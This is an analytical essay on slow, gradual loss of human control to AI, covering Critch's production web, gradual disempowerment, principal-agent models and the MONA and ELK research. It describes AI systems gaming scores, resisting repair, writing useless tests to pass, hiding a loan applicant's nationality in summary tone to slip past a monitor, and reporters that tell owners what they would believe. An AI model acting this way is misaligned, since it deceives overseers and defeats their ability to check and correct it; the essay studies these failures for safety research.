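AI systems may resist repairs because repairs lower their scores. They could deceive people about how things are going, or resist more openly by cutting off money for research into better systems or undermining the leaders of a reform movement. Clarke thinks open resistance is likely only if the systems are fairly general. A narrow system that has to minimise complaints by the end of the day has no reason to plan a ten-year campaign.

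The mechanisms differ in how much they depend on people not knowing things.

| Mechanism | Would it stop people who knew everything? |
|---|---|
| Collective action | Yes. Each department, company or country still loses by going first. |
| Regulatory capture | Mostly. Lobbyists mislead people, but they can also win openly when a few gain a lot and many lose a little. |
| Genuine ambiguity | No, except where people know the facts and want different things. |
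| Dependency | Yes, although the lost skills are themselves a kind of knowledge. |
| Opposition | Open resistance would, but deception would not. |

Clarke says that collective action problems, regulatory capture and ambiguity can all operate while the long-term harm is apparent to at least some people. Those three mostly explain delay, while dependency and opposition explain why the delay becomes permanent. Shah thought the latter two were the main reasons to expect lock-in. Both can keep people who fully understand the problem from acting, which supports this view.

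But dependency builds up over years. A hospital that cannot work without its AI system today could have worked without it a decade ago, and people who understood the danger then might have kept the medical schools open. A defender of this reading has to add that they would have closed the schools anyway, because any hospital that kept training doctors would have had higher costs than its competitors.

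The adoption of farming, another of Clarke's precedents, shows how this could happen. Early farmers were probably less healthy than the foragers around them, though researchers dispute some of the evidence. But farming supported more people, and the larger groups displaced the smaller ones. After a few generations a village could not go back, because it had too many people to feed by hunting and gathering and had lost some of the skills. A forager who foresaw this would still have had to choose between farming and losing her land.

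Climate change is the more familiar case of people understanding a problem and failing to act on it. Clarke notes that five oil companies have spent €251 million on lobbying the European Union since 2010. But Clarke also thinks that doubt about the science, which lasted into the 1990s, probably delayed action. Ignorance and inability to act both contributed to the delay, so the example can't show what people would have done if they had fully understood the problem from the start.

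### What the Māori chiefs knew

Clarke considers the colonisation of New Zealand the closest precedent for the slow-failure story, and Shah agreed that it fits surprisingly well. The Māori were the only people in the country in 1769, but by 1872 the British had considerable influence over its future.

At first, the British offered Māori tribes guns and metal tools for land. Tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars, which Māori tribes fought against one another. So a chief could foresee that selling land would bring more settlers and still have to sell, because his neighbours were buying muskets.

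Trade also made the Māori richer at first, and most early contact was peaceful. About 540 chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi in 1840, knowing that it would bring more settlers. Clarke considers this a case of genuine ambiguity, since a sensible chief could have thought the arrangement was good. In 1848 the British bought more than 30 per cent of the country for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money, according to Clarke. Once the British were well established, they broke agreements about land use, passed a law in 1863 that let them confiscate more land, and fought the tribes that resisted. Clarke concludes, echoing Part I, that Māori values became one of many influences on New Zealand's future, and not a particularly strong one.

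Some of what happened did depend on ignorance. The chiefs gave up sovereignty in the English text of the treaty, but most of them signed the Māori text, in which they granted the Crown something closer to governorship and kept their authority over their lands. Many chiefs therefore didn't know what the British would later claim they had agreed to.

An episode that Clarke leaves out is better evidence that understanding may not be enough. In 1858 several tribes in the central North Island chose a king, largely to stop land sales. They were right that they were losing their country through these sales, and uniting to stop them was the right remedy, but they did it about twenty years too late. In 1840 there had been perhaps 80,000 Māori and 2,000 settlers; by 1858 the settlers were slightly more numerous. British troops invaded the king's territory in 1863, and the government confiscated much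 of it.

The loss was partly reversed. The Ngāi Tahu tribe, which had sold the land in the 1848 purchase, began complaining about broken promises within about a year and reached a settlement with the government in 1998. The settlement was possible because the settlers' descendants had courts and some of them came to believe that their ancestors had acted wrongly. Machines that pursue profit or low crime figures might never come to believe that they had done wrong.

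### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a story in which people learn what is happening but die anyway. He imagines software that can do most of a manager's job. Companies that use it grow faster than those that don't, so nearly all companies adopt it. Automated companies in mining, construction and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with one another, forming a network Critch calls the production web. Within a few years, these companies need no people. They retire their workers on generous terms and sell goods to everybody very cheaply.

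People then "realize with collective certainty" that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival. By then the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs, so nobody can shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines don't need.

Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but some countries relax their rules to attract business, and the stricter ones have to follow or become unimportant. Some citizens ask their governments to shut down the production web. The governments find that this would require a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

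The ending stays the same because competition drives it, and who takes each step makes little difference. Critch compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and he hurries to catch up. Changing the whole group's mind may be easier than keeping a single friend away from the restaurant.

The people in Critch's story eventually regain their understanding, but they lack it in the years when it might have helped, and by the time they have it they can no longer act. Regulators can't work out how the companies produce so much, and board members can't tell whether their own firms are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". The courts can't help either, because under US competition law they mainly consider whether consumers are worse off, and consumers are getting bargains. The version in which rules are relaxed is the best evidence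 that ignorance isn't essential to the story, since a country that understood the danger would face the same pressure to relax its rules.

Christiano was not convinced, and asked why an AI chief executive that was aligned with its shareholders wouldn't sit down with the board and explain where things were heading. Critch replied that the board would already have told it to stop checking in, because the meetings slowed the company down. Every board would want the others to start checking again, but none could go first without its company falling behind. Christiano thought that a system which keeps its owners content while drifting away from what they want is simply misaligned.

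He also doubted that competition would punish people very much for looking after themselves. Suppose everyone else saves and reinvests 99 per cent of their income, while one group saves 95 per cent and lives on the rest. If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the group keeps this fraction of its original share of the world's wealth:

*G*^(0.95/0.99 − 1)

Here *G* is how many times larger the economy has become. When the economy has grown 10,000-fold, the group still has about 69 per cent of its original share. Christiano's own estimate was about half. Either way, the loss is slow enough that people who understood the situation could afford to stay alive and comfortable for a very long time. The calculation assumes that nobody takes the group's wealth by force, but the Māori in New Zealand lost much of theirs to confiscation and war.

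### Having nothing to withhold

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. They answer "Not necessarily", and the obstacle they describe is corporate influence more than ignorance. If people use the state to protect their jobs, companies that profit from replacing them will spend some of those profits to change state policy and public opinion. This would make the companies even richer and the next attempt at reform harder.

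The main argument concerns bargaining power. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they depend on people. About 60 per cent of US national income goes to labour. Governments need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs soldiers and police who will obey. People can therefore strike, refuse orders or rebel, and rulers have to take that possibility into account even when nobody does. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to listen to them less. If AI systems did the work, generated the tax revenue and staffed the army, every state could become like that. Even a perfectly informed population would then have little leverage, because a general strike would not disrupt anything.

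Some fixes would make the problem worse. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them.

Kulveit and colleagues also describe a loss of understanding. They cite Christiano's 2019 post when they argue that AI labour may be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee. They expect laws that nobody can follow without a machine's help. They also compare people to cattle on an industrial farm, in "systems they neither comprehend nor influence".

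The argument seems to depend more on people losing influence than on their losing comprehension. Most medieval peasants couldn't read the laws they lived under, but their lords relied on them for food and so had a reason not to starve them. People who understood every law but contributed nothing the state needed would not have that protection. Better understanding would still help if it came early enough for people to use their bargaining power before they lost it.

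### Would people reverse the damage?

Shulman's objection, that people with fairly well-aligned AI would quickly use it to align AI better and undo the harm, applies here too. He expected an outcome at one extreme or the other, but he could also imagine AI systems taking over the United States and China while Japan's AI assistants and robot army stay under human control.

He made a more detailed case in reply to Critch. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China together make up roughly 40 per cent of the world economy, and he thought their share of AI and computing was even larger. He argued that a few governments could therefore force a slowdown. They regulate companies and invade small countries for much weaker reasons than preventing human extinction, and they have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. If their AI advisers were honest enough to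 warn them that an unrestrained race would kill them and everyone else, he thought they would be able to reach an agreement and willing to give up a great deal for it.

If Shulman is right, people who really understood the danger could usually act on it, so the story works only if people do not understand it. But he assumes honest advisers, which people in the slow-failure story do not have. His argument is also about leaders who face imminent death. It is less persuasive if the harm is a shrinking share of influence over a future none of them will live to see, and their voters are getting richer every year.

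A newer critique starts from ordinary people instead of governments. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) argues that gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, treat society as passive. These scenarios are full of feedback that makes things worse and have almost none that slows things down. He argues that people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to win rules on the use of AI. The workers AI threatens now are often highly skilled, so they may organise better than the machine-breakers did.

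Jedlička expects conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost jobs or autonomy to it. He also expects countries to diverge because their institutions differ. His term "social singularity" means a break in social life that people cause by anticipating very powerful AI. A warning about AI could therefore turn out to be false because it led people to prevent what it predicted.

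Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues say little about revolt, beyond suggesting that automated security forces could predict and prevent it. His precedents support him less well, since the textile workers knew exactly what the machines were doing to their wages and still lost. He grants that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived, that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order, and that some futures may still end in disempowerment. A struggle between loyalists and radicals also looks much like the civil war that the governments Critch describes are unwilling to start. People can resist without regaining control, especially when many of their neighbours are on the other side.

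His point about divergence is harder to answer, because a permanent, worldwide loss of influence would have to happen in Europe and China as well as the United States. Kulveit and colleagues reply in effect that abstaining would not help for long. If some countries give up AI's economic benefits to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may be those whose citizens have the least influence.

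### Would shared knowledge be enough?

Whether shared knowledge would let countries stop together depends partly on what they would learn. In a simple example, two countries can each slow down or race. Each number measures how good the result is for the country making the choice, under one of two assumptions about what racing does.

| The other country | Slow down | Race, if racing pays | Race, if racing is ruinous |
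|---|---|---|---|
| Slows down | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Races | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If racing is advantageous, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both race and get a payoff of 1, although both could have had 3 if neither had raced. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and the countries can understand it perfectly and still not escape it without an agreement that somebody can enforce.

If racing is ruinous even for the winner, a country does best by slowing down, provided that its rival does too. Knowledge helps a great deal in this case, because leaders who had wrongly believed that racing would benefit them would change their minds on learning the truth. They would then need only to be confident that their rivals had learned it and would act on it. The governments Shulman describes are in this position. The states that slow down in Christiano's story seem instead to be in a prisoner's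 dilemma, since they lose power to rivals who do well, at least for a while.

In both cases a country has to know what its rival is doing. An agreement to slow down is of little use if neither side can tell whether the other has a hidden data centre. A society that had lost its knowledge of results would find such agreements very hard to keep, so some of the apparent inability to act may be ignorance of what others are doing.

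The same is true within a country. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter described a hundred people in a square, each of whom will riot once enough others have started. One needs nobody else, another needs one other person, the next needs two, and so on up to ninety-nine. All of them end up rioting. But if the person who needs one other needed two instead, only one person would riot, even though the crowd would be almost equally angry. Similarly, the many people in Christiano's story who sense that something has gone wrong might do nothing because each is waiting for the others.

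Something like a real test of this view began in 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", and warned that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom. The leaders of OpenAI and other companies also made new commitments, which experts assess in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). The general public is also hearing about the slower danger, gradual disempowerment, which CBS News explained in October in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* (2026).

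Engineers at these companies can still stop a training run, and governments can still regulate them, so the companies are in a much better position than the people at the end of Christiano's story. If they slow down together, this will show that shared knowledge can be enough for people to act while they still have this power. If they keep racing, it will be hard to blame ignorance, since the people in charge have described the danger themselves.

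## Whether hidden methods matter when results are visible

People who can still restrain their AI systems have to decide what to watch. On the results reading, they can leave the methods to the systems as long as they can see the results. On the methods reading, seeing the results isn't enough. Economists have worked on a similar question since the 1970s, using models in which one party, the principal, hires another, the agent, whose work the principal cannot fully see. Examples include a landowner and her tenant farmer, or a city council and the AI system that runs its police.

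### Hidden work and distorted measures

In 1979 the economist Bengt Holmström analysed hidden action. The landowner can see the harvest but not how hard the tenant worked, and a poor harvest may mean either laziness or drought. If she could see the work, she would simply pay a fixed wage for it. Since she can't, she has to pay more after a good harvest, and the tenant then bears the risk of a drought. If he dislikes risk, she must pay him extra to accept it or settle for less work. In a simplified form of Holmström's result, the best pay *w* after a harvest *x* satisfies:

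1/*u*′(*w*) = λ + μ*L*(*x*)

Here *u*′(*w*) is how much the tenant values one more pound, which falls as his pay rises. *L*(*x*) measures how strongly the harvest suggests he worked hard, and λ and μ are constants. If the landowner can see the work, μ is zero and she pays the same wage whatever the harvest. If she can't, μ is positive, and he earns more after a harvest that suggests hard work.

Hidden methods therefore matter in this model even though the results are visible, but only because luck affects the harvest and the tenant dislikes risk. If the tenant didn't mind risk, the landowner could charge him a fixed rent, let him keep the harvest and never visit the farm. Because he does, she gains from anything that helps her judge his effort, such as a rainfall record.

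In 1991 Holmström and Paul Milgrom added a second problem. Most jobs involve several tasks, and some are easier to measure than others. Teachers paid by their pupils' test scores will spend less time encouraging curiosity. A flat salary may lead to better teaching, as long as teachers are willing to do some of the unmeasured work anyway.

George Baker showed in 2002 how to describe a distorted measure precisely. Reported crime and actual crime may rise and fall together for decades because both follow the economy. For someone setting incentives, that correlation matters less than whether the *actions* that lower reported crime also reduce actual crime.

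### Ten hours of police work

Suppose an AI system has 10 hours to spend on policing. An hour of preventing crime is worth 3 to the city and adds 1 to the system's score. An hour of suppressing complaints is worth −1 to the city and adds 2 to the score. The system does whatever its training rewards, and this reward plays the role of an employee's pay.

| What the council rewards | How the system spends its 10 hours | Score | True value |
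|---|---|---|---|
| The score | Suppressing complaints | 20 | −10 |
| The true value, without seeing the hours | Preventing crime | 10 | 30 |
| Hours of prevention, which it can see | Preventing crime | 10 | 30 |

Here, knowing the results can replace knowing the methods, and vice versa. A council that knows the results can reward them and ignore how the system spends its time. A council that sees the hours, and knows what an hour of each activity is worth, can work out the results. But both councils need the numbers 3 and −1, which require knowledge of values because they depend partly on how bad the council thinks it is to ignore a victim.

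Baker's method treats the true value and the score as two directions, (3, −1) and (1, 2), and looks at the angle between them:

cos θ = (3 × 1 + (−1) × 2) / (√10 × √5) ≈ 0.14

The angle θ is about 82 degrees. At 0 degrees the score would be a perfect guide, and at 90 degrees rewarding it would achieve nothing. Suppose the agent could work as long as it liked instead of a fixed 10 hours, and *h* hours of either activity gave it a disutility of *h*²/2. The best possible bonus based on the score would then capture only about 2 per cent of what the council could gain by rewarding the true value.

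### Where the exchange breaks down

The example leaves out activities that nobody on the council has thought of. Suppose the system finds that it can pay burglars to work in the next city, which scores 3 an hour but is worth −5 because the council cares about its neighbours. A council that monitors how the system spends its hours may see only "community outreach" and not know what it is worth. The system would gain nothing from the trick if the council rewarded the true value instead. When machines can invent new methods, it is therefore better to know the results, if people really can know them.

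Delay has the opposite effect, because knowing the results is enough only if they arrive before the damage becomes permanent. If the system saves money by closing the school for detectives, the loss may not show for eight years, and by then the city can't easily reopen the school. Someone who understood the plan could have objected on the first day.

Luck matters less for AI than for a tenant farmer, because nobody has to compensate a machine for bearing risk. But luck still slows learning. If crime depends mostly on the economy, the council may need many years or many cities to find out which policing works, unless it knows something about the methods.

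Now suppose the task is putting cameras on every corner. The council values an hour of this work at 4, but after careful thought it would value it at −2. The system spends all 10 hours putting up cameras, whether the council rewards results or supervises methods. The council counts a gain of 40 when it has really lost 20. Full knowledge of both results and methods doesn't help, because the mistake is in the council's own standard.

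The example also assumes that the council can set and enforce the rewards, which the councillors who couldn't remove their police AI were unable to do. And it assumes that the council can observe the true value directly. If the council sees only a report that the system can influence, it is rewarding another score instead of the true value.

### Hanson's twelve-year-old ruler

Robin Hanson thought the economics of delegation gave little reason to expect a catastrophe. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, he argued that if agents do twice as much for people, the losses from imperfect delegation should also roughly double, so people still gain overall. Economists have found that many things make delegation harder, including hidden information, noisy results, impatience and agents who can easily coordinate with one another, but they have not found that smarter agents are worse, other things being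 equal. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses are still modest.

Hanson imagined a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs people to manage the kingdom. It is far from obvious that the child would do worse with more capable ministers, and Hanson suspected the child would do better. He thought anyone who believed AI was radically different should have to make the case.

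Hanson assumes that the child knows what she wants and can see, at least roughly, whether she is getting it, but not that she understands how the ministers work. If the harvest fails and soldiers go unpaid, even a twelve-year-old can dismiss the treasurer. His argument therefore works well against the view that hidden methods are harmful in themselves. It is weaker against the results reading, on which the treasurer also writes the only report on the harvest. Some of the difficulties Hanson lists may also get worse with AI, since copies of one system may coordinate more easily than human ministers.

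In their 2020 review, *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson looked for models that resembled the AI case. Most models assume the principal knows every action the agent could take, even if she can't see which one it chose. In the policing example, a council with that knowledge could catch the system from its score alone, because a system that works for 10 hours can reach 20 only by suppressing complaints all day. Models with a principal less rational than her agent were also very rare, and Carlier and Davidson found two after a long search and conversations with several specialists.

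The economist Daniel Garrett answered a question about an AI system rewarded for reducing carbon dioxide. Its owner thinks the only way to do this is to capture the gas, but the system finds a chemical reaction that would reduce it and also kill everyone. Garrett said such a model was easy to write down, and that economists may have given it little attention because the conclusion is so immediate. He warned against taking their silence as evidence that such things can't happen.

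Hanson replied in the comments that ordinary people are also unaware of much of what their agents could do. If this caused large losses that the standard models failed to explain, economists would have had good reason to study it. He also said that supply and demand is a useful model even though its conclusions follow quite directly from its assumptions. This is a fair response to the charge that such models are uninteresting. But a model can't show how likely an owner is to overlook a lethal option, and the disagreement is mostly about that likelihood.

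Carlier and Davidson drop the assumption that principals know which methods are available, but elsewhere they rely on people noticing results. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, had objected to Hanson that the models depend on courts enforcing contracts, and that courts might not be able to control advanced AI. Carlier and Davidson answered that if people couldn't enforce contracts with AI systems, they would "promptly realise and stop using AIs". People in the slow-failure story might not realise this, or might keep using AIs because they found the losses small and the benefits large.

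Christiano's replies depend less on ignorance than either side's arguments do. He told Carlier and Davidson that he expected only ordinary agency rents, and that he worried about what AI systems would later do with these extra gains. He and Hanson agreed that a machine doesn't become rich just by being clever, since its owner can take what it earns. In Christiano's words, "Agency rents are what makes the AI rich." A landowner may profit from a dishonest steward every year and still be in trouble when the steward has saved enough to hire soldiers. This could happen even if she knew the size of every harvest, as long as enough of his work stayed hidden for him to keep something back. Christiano assumes that people know their values, since he says they care about their share of influence over the future.

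The size of these rents is an open question. Wei Dai asked why competition wouldn't eliminate them, with AI systems in effect bidding against each other. Carlier and Davidson accepted that imperfect monitoring doesn't guarantee rents, and changed their text to say that AI systems *could* earn some. Copying an AI system is much easier than training another human expert, which should increase competition, but harder and more opaque tasks should push rents up.

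### Ability and reward

Tobias Baumann objected to an earlier step in Christiano's story. He agreed that machine learning at the time struggled with goals that are hard to measure, but he saw this as a limitation of current methods rather than a fundamental property of advanced AI. He thought a system with general intelligence should be able to pursue such goals, as people sometimes do.

Christiano granted this, since his forecast was only about training by trial and error. But he thought that getting past this limitation would, in a real sense, require "solving alignment".

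The policing example helps explain that remark. The system could know that prevention is worth 3 and suppression −1, and could explain the difference clearly to the council, but it will still suppress complaints if training rewards the score. Baumann is right about what a general AI could pursue, but somebody has to get it to pursue that goal. Christiano later said that people would rely more on training by outcomes as they came to understand less, which would make this harder.

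Another commenter asked why engineers couldn't try many measurements and keep those that held up best. This would often help. The council could also count injuries treated in hospital, so that an hour of prevention earns 2 more points and an hour of suppression earns none. Prevention would then score 3 points an hour in total and suppression 2, so the system would prevent crime even though the first measure still has the same flaw. This works until the system finds a way to improve both numbers without making anyone safer.

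### Rewarding steps that a person approves

Instead of looking for a better measure of results, engineers can reward each step according to whether a person thinks it is a good idea. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a version of this at Google DeepMind. Rohin Shah, who had argued with Ofer about how easily people can interpret machines, was the senior author. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Roughly, each method trains a system to choose the action at step *i* that maximises:

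- ordinary reinforcement learning: *r*ᵢ + *r*ᵢ₊₁ + … + *r*ₙ
- MONA: *r*ᵢ + *A*ᵢ

Here *r* is the reward at each step, *n* is the last step, and *A*ᵢ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing the action's results. Ordinary training can reward a system for setting up a trick now that raises its reward at step *n*. MONA doesn't credit the earlier action with that later reward, so the system has no incentive to prepare a trick unless the preparation itself looks good to the overseer.

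In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model rated whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The ordinary and MONA versions used the same rewards, but the program's reward influenced how the model learned to write tests only in the ordinary version. The team trained each version ten times. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary version had begun to cheat. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA version scored lower on its own tests but did better on good tests the researchers had kept back.

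Rewarding a result that nobody could tamper with would probably have prevented this cheating. If the team had rewarded the model for passing the hidden tests, the model would have had little reason to write useless tests. The experiment therefore fits the delegation model, in which people can rely on judging the work when they can't measure its true value.

The second experiment is harder to reconcile with the results reading. The model first summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only its summary. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. The researchers built the data so that the correct decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. That decision matched the applicant's finances only 70 per cent of the time. With 1 point for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model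 that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

The ordinary model scored above 0.4 while almost never triggering the monitor. It had learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary. When the team changed only "Welsh" to "English", the summary became gloomier. Across the test applications, such changes made the model's decisions much worse. The MONA model scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and the changes made no difference to it.

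A bank that looked only at the ordinary model's decisions would have been delighted, since they matched the records so well. The problem was how the model reached them. Discrimination is also a result, so a defender of the results reading can say that the bank left it out of its measure. But the bank would have had to look into the method to learn that there was discrimination to measure. The monitor didn't cause the concealment. In one run the team accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information. The team thinks the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training began.

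The third experiment used a small grid on which a simulated agent can push two boxes into a hole. The agent is supposed to push in only one, and a camera ends the game when it sees this happen. By blocking the camera with one box, the agent can push in both and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the original team's released data and adds a pilot study in which a simple trained program gives the approval.

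| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the intended task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The ideal approval came from a calculation with the right way to play built in, which no real overseer would have. Heath's last row shows how much this may matter. With learned approval, the agent didn't cheat, but it usually failed at the task, so it may have been unable to cheat. Heath used a few thousand training steps at most, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each version once. Longer training might restore the agent's ability or bring back the cheating.

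Farquhar and colleagues found that the source of the approval also matters. In another version of the loan experiment, they based the approval on what happened when a separate, unchanging model read the summary and made the decision. The first model soon learned to write summaries whose tone steered the second, so nationality affected the decisions again. A prediction market could fail in the same way. Traders who noticed the hidden signal would correctly forecast a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why. The team therefore disagrees with Liang and colleagues, whose chatbots gave shoppers better advice when evaluators saw a simulated outcome before rating them. Farquhar and colleagues think that for future superhuman systems, it would be safer to ask in advance whether a plan makes sense.

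MONA doesn't help with cheating that takes only one step, such as writing a program that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. Even with MONA, a system can gain by making a bad step look good to its overseer, so the overseer's judgement becomes a proxy too. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports this kind of failure in a model trained to write critiques, which was rewarded for reaching the right verdict and for resembling human critiques. Late in training it kept repeating the same critique, which raised the reward for resemblance while the reward for correct verdicts fell.

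Step rewards can also mislead an honest system. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) proves that maximising them leads to the best final outcome only if the best action, judged by where it eventually leads, always scores higher than any worse one. A score based only on the latest step can break this rule because it leaves out earlier evidence. For example, if a detective interviews a suspect who has already been ruled out, someone who reads only today's report may mistake the interview for diligent work.

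Much current research therefore tries to combine the two kinds of reward. In *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization*, Yang, Gan and colleagues (2026) address the problem that common outcome-based methods give every decision in a task the same credit, whether it helped or not. They use feedback on individual steps to divide the credit for the final result. This may produce more capable systems, but it doesn't offer MONA's protection, because the final result still determines how much credit there is to share. In the loan experiment, the ordinary model cheated even though it had rewards at both steps.

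Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, partly because it may make them less capable. Their example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to top players, who later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer who approved only moves that made sense at the time would probably have trained the program not to play it. Similarly, a city council that rewarded only steps it understood would never have closed the car park at four, and would have had more crime.

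## Whether results can be known without understanding the methods

A city council can learn from hospitals and insurers that crime has fallen, even if it doesn't understand any of the instructions its police system gives. But to trust those figures, the council has to assume that none of the system's methods can change what a hospital writes down. If one could, the figures could show a fall in crime whether the city had become safer or more dangerous, and the council would have to find out how they were produced before it could conclude anything about crime.

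The results reading and the methods reading might therefore describe one failure at two stages. In Christiano's 2021 story, people lose track of methods years before they lose track of results, and good measurements make up for the loss for most of that time. If the measurements were bound to fail eventually because nobody understood the methods, there would be little point in arguing about which loss caused the failure.

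### The guarded diamond

Christiano founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center in 2021, and its theoretical work came to focus on this problem. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a vault that holds a diamond. An AI operates the locks, alarms and other machinery, which are too complicated for the owner to run herself. She can watch the vault through a camera.

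In this design, which Shulman had asked Christiano about in 2019, people rate a predictor's forecasts of what the camera will show, and the system takes the actions whose forecast is rated highest. The owner can't follow most of the actions, but she can see whether the forecast shows the diamond still on its pedestal. The camera will also show a diamond if someone has swapped the real one for a fake or interfered with the camera, and she would rate that recording highly too.

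She could install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues think independent sensors are worth having but don't want to rely on them, partly because a good enough planner might find a way around them all. They also dislike the idea of an owner having to keep adding sensors to protect her diamond from her own security system.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" suggests asking the predictor instead. To forecast correctly what a camera will show after someone tampers with it, the predictor must somehow have predicted the tampering. If the owner could get a truthful "no" to the question "Is the diamond still in the room?", she would reject the plan without needing to learn how the theft worked. If the proposal succeeded, people could know the results of a plan without understanding its methods, even when the plan came from a machine far beyond human understanding.

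### Two ways to answer the same question

The owner can add a second part to the predictor, a reporter that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions in ordinary language. She trains it on cases simple enough for people to be sure what happened, including some clumsy attempts to interfere with the camera. She hopes it will keep answering truthfully in cases that nobody can follow.

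Two very different reporters would do perfectly in this training. The direct translator finds whatever in the predictor's calculations stands for the diamond and puts it into words. The human simulator works out what a person who saw the recording and the actions would believe, and reports that.

| Case | Is the diamond there? | What a person would believe | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
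| Ordinary day, in the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clumsy theft, in the training data | No | No | No | No |
| Theft too subtle for people to follow | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Only the last row separates the human simulator from the honest reporter, and it can't go into the training data because nobody could label it correctly. If people mislabel even a few training cases, the human simulator copies the mistakes and scores better than the honest reporter.

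Christiano and colleagues propose a fix and then look for a case that would defeat it. In one fix, a trusted person could secretly stage thefts that fool other people, and then label the recordings herself. A reporter that imitated an ordinary viewer would get these recordings wrong. But a reporter that imitated an extremely careful viewer, who checks for every trick a person could think of, would get them right and still miss a trick that no person could think of.

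Another fix is to favour simpler reporters, because the human simulator needs a whole model of how a person thinks, while the translator only has to find a few concepts. But translation gets harder as the predictor gets more complicated, and the model of a person stays the same size, so the simulator may eventually become the simpler of the two.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a contest entry that received an honourable mention. The entry compares two worlds that look identical on camera, one where the diamond is safe and one where the camera has been hacked and the diamond stolen. The human simulator gives the same answers in both, so trainers could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could earn that reward by basing its answers on a hidden detail unrelated to the diamond.

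This doesn't show that ordinary training would produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find, and they reject any method that fails in even one conceivable case. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance that a method meeting this standard exists. But their argument does show that a reporter's perfect record on questions people can check is weak evidence about its answers to questions they can't.

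### Choosing tomorrow's self

The owner presumably cares about more than her diamond. Christiano and colleagues still want the reporter to answer only plain factual questions, such as whether the people on camera are real and unharmed, and not questions about what would be good. People would leave the hard questions about what they want to their future selves, as in Christiano's earlier argument about flexible influence.

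They sketch how an AI system could act on this. It considers many possible futures, each with a version of its owner who is one day older. The owner uses the reporter's answers to choose the version she would most trust to decide for her. She might prefer one who had dinner to one who missed a meal. That version then chooses among possible successors who are another day older, and so on for a very long time. The AI system predicts how this would go and picks the plan that the last person in the chain would like best. It doesn't need to predict her opinions in detail, because it can keep people safe and gather resources until they know what they want.

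Small errors could add up along the chain. Christiano and colleagues reply that people already run this risk, because what someone does today affects who will make her decisions tomorrow. They also assume that it is fairly easy to keep people safe and reasonably happy while AI systems compete on their behalf, and that people can wait for answers without losing too much. The slow-failure story gives some reason to doubt both assumptions.

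Plain factual questions also fail to reveal subtle manipulation. Suppose the owner watches a ten-second advertisement designed by a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips in the world. Five years later, she decides to devote her life to making them. She would not have noticed anything wrong on any single day, and every factual answer about her health and safety would have been true.

Christiano and colleagues hope to deal with this by comparing many versions of her who saw different advertisements. She would have been equally happy to become any of them, and almost all of them think the paperclip plan is a bad one, so the AI system should not give much weight to the exception. They also see that the average opinion could be a mad one. If people could stay sane in only one kind of atmosphere, most of the versions in other atmospheres would go mad. They would therefore also favour conditions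 close to those people are adapted to.

An AI system that follows the majority can also discount the one version of a person who is right. In Wei Dai's example, a slave owner's AI keeps abolitionist pamphlets away from him, and perhaps only one version of him in a thousand would ever have read the pamphlet that changed his mind.

### Shah's expectation

Rohin Shah expected people to use AI to improve their own reasoning, which would solve Part I by default. He pointed out that Christiano had been promoting the same approach. It also applies to the vault, where AI assistants could teach the owner enough about electronics to recognise the theft, or do the research needed to discover how such a theft might work.

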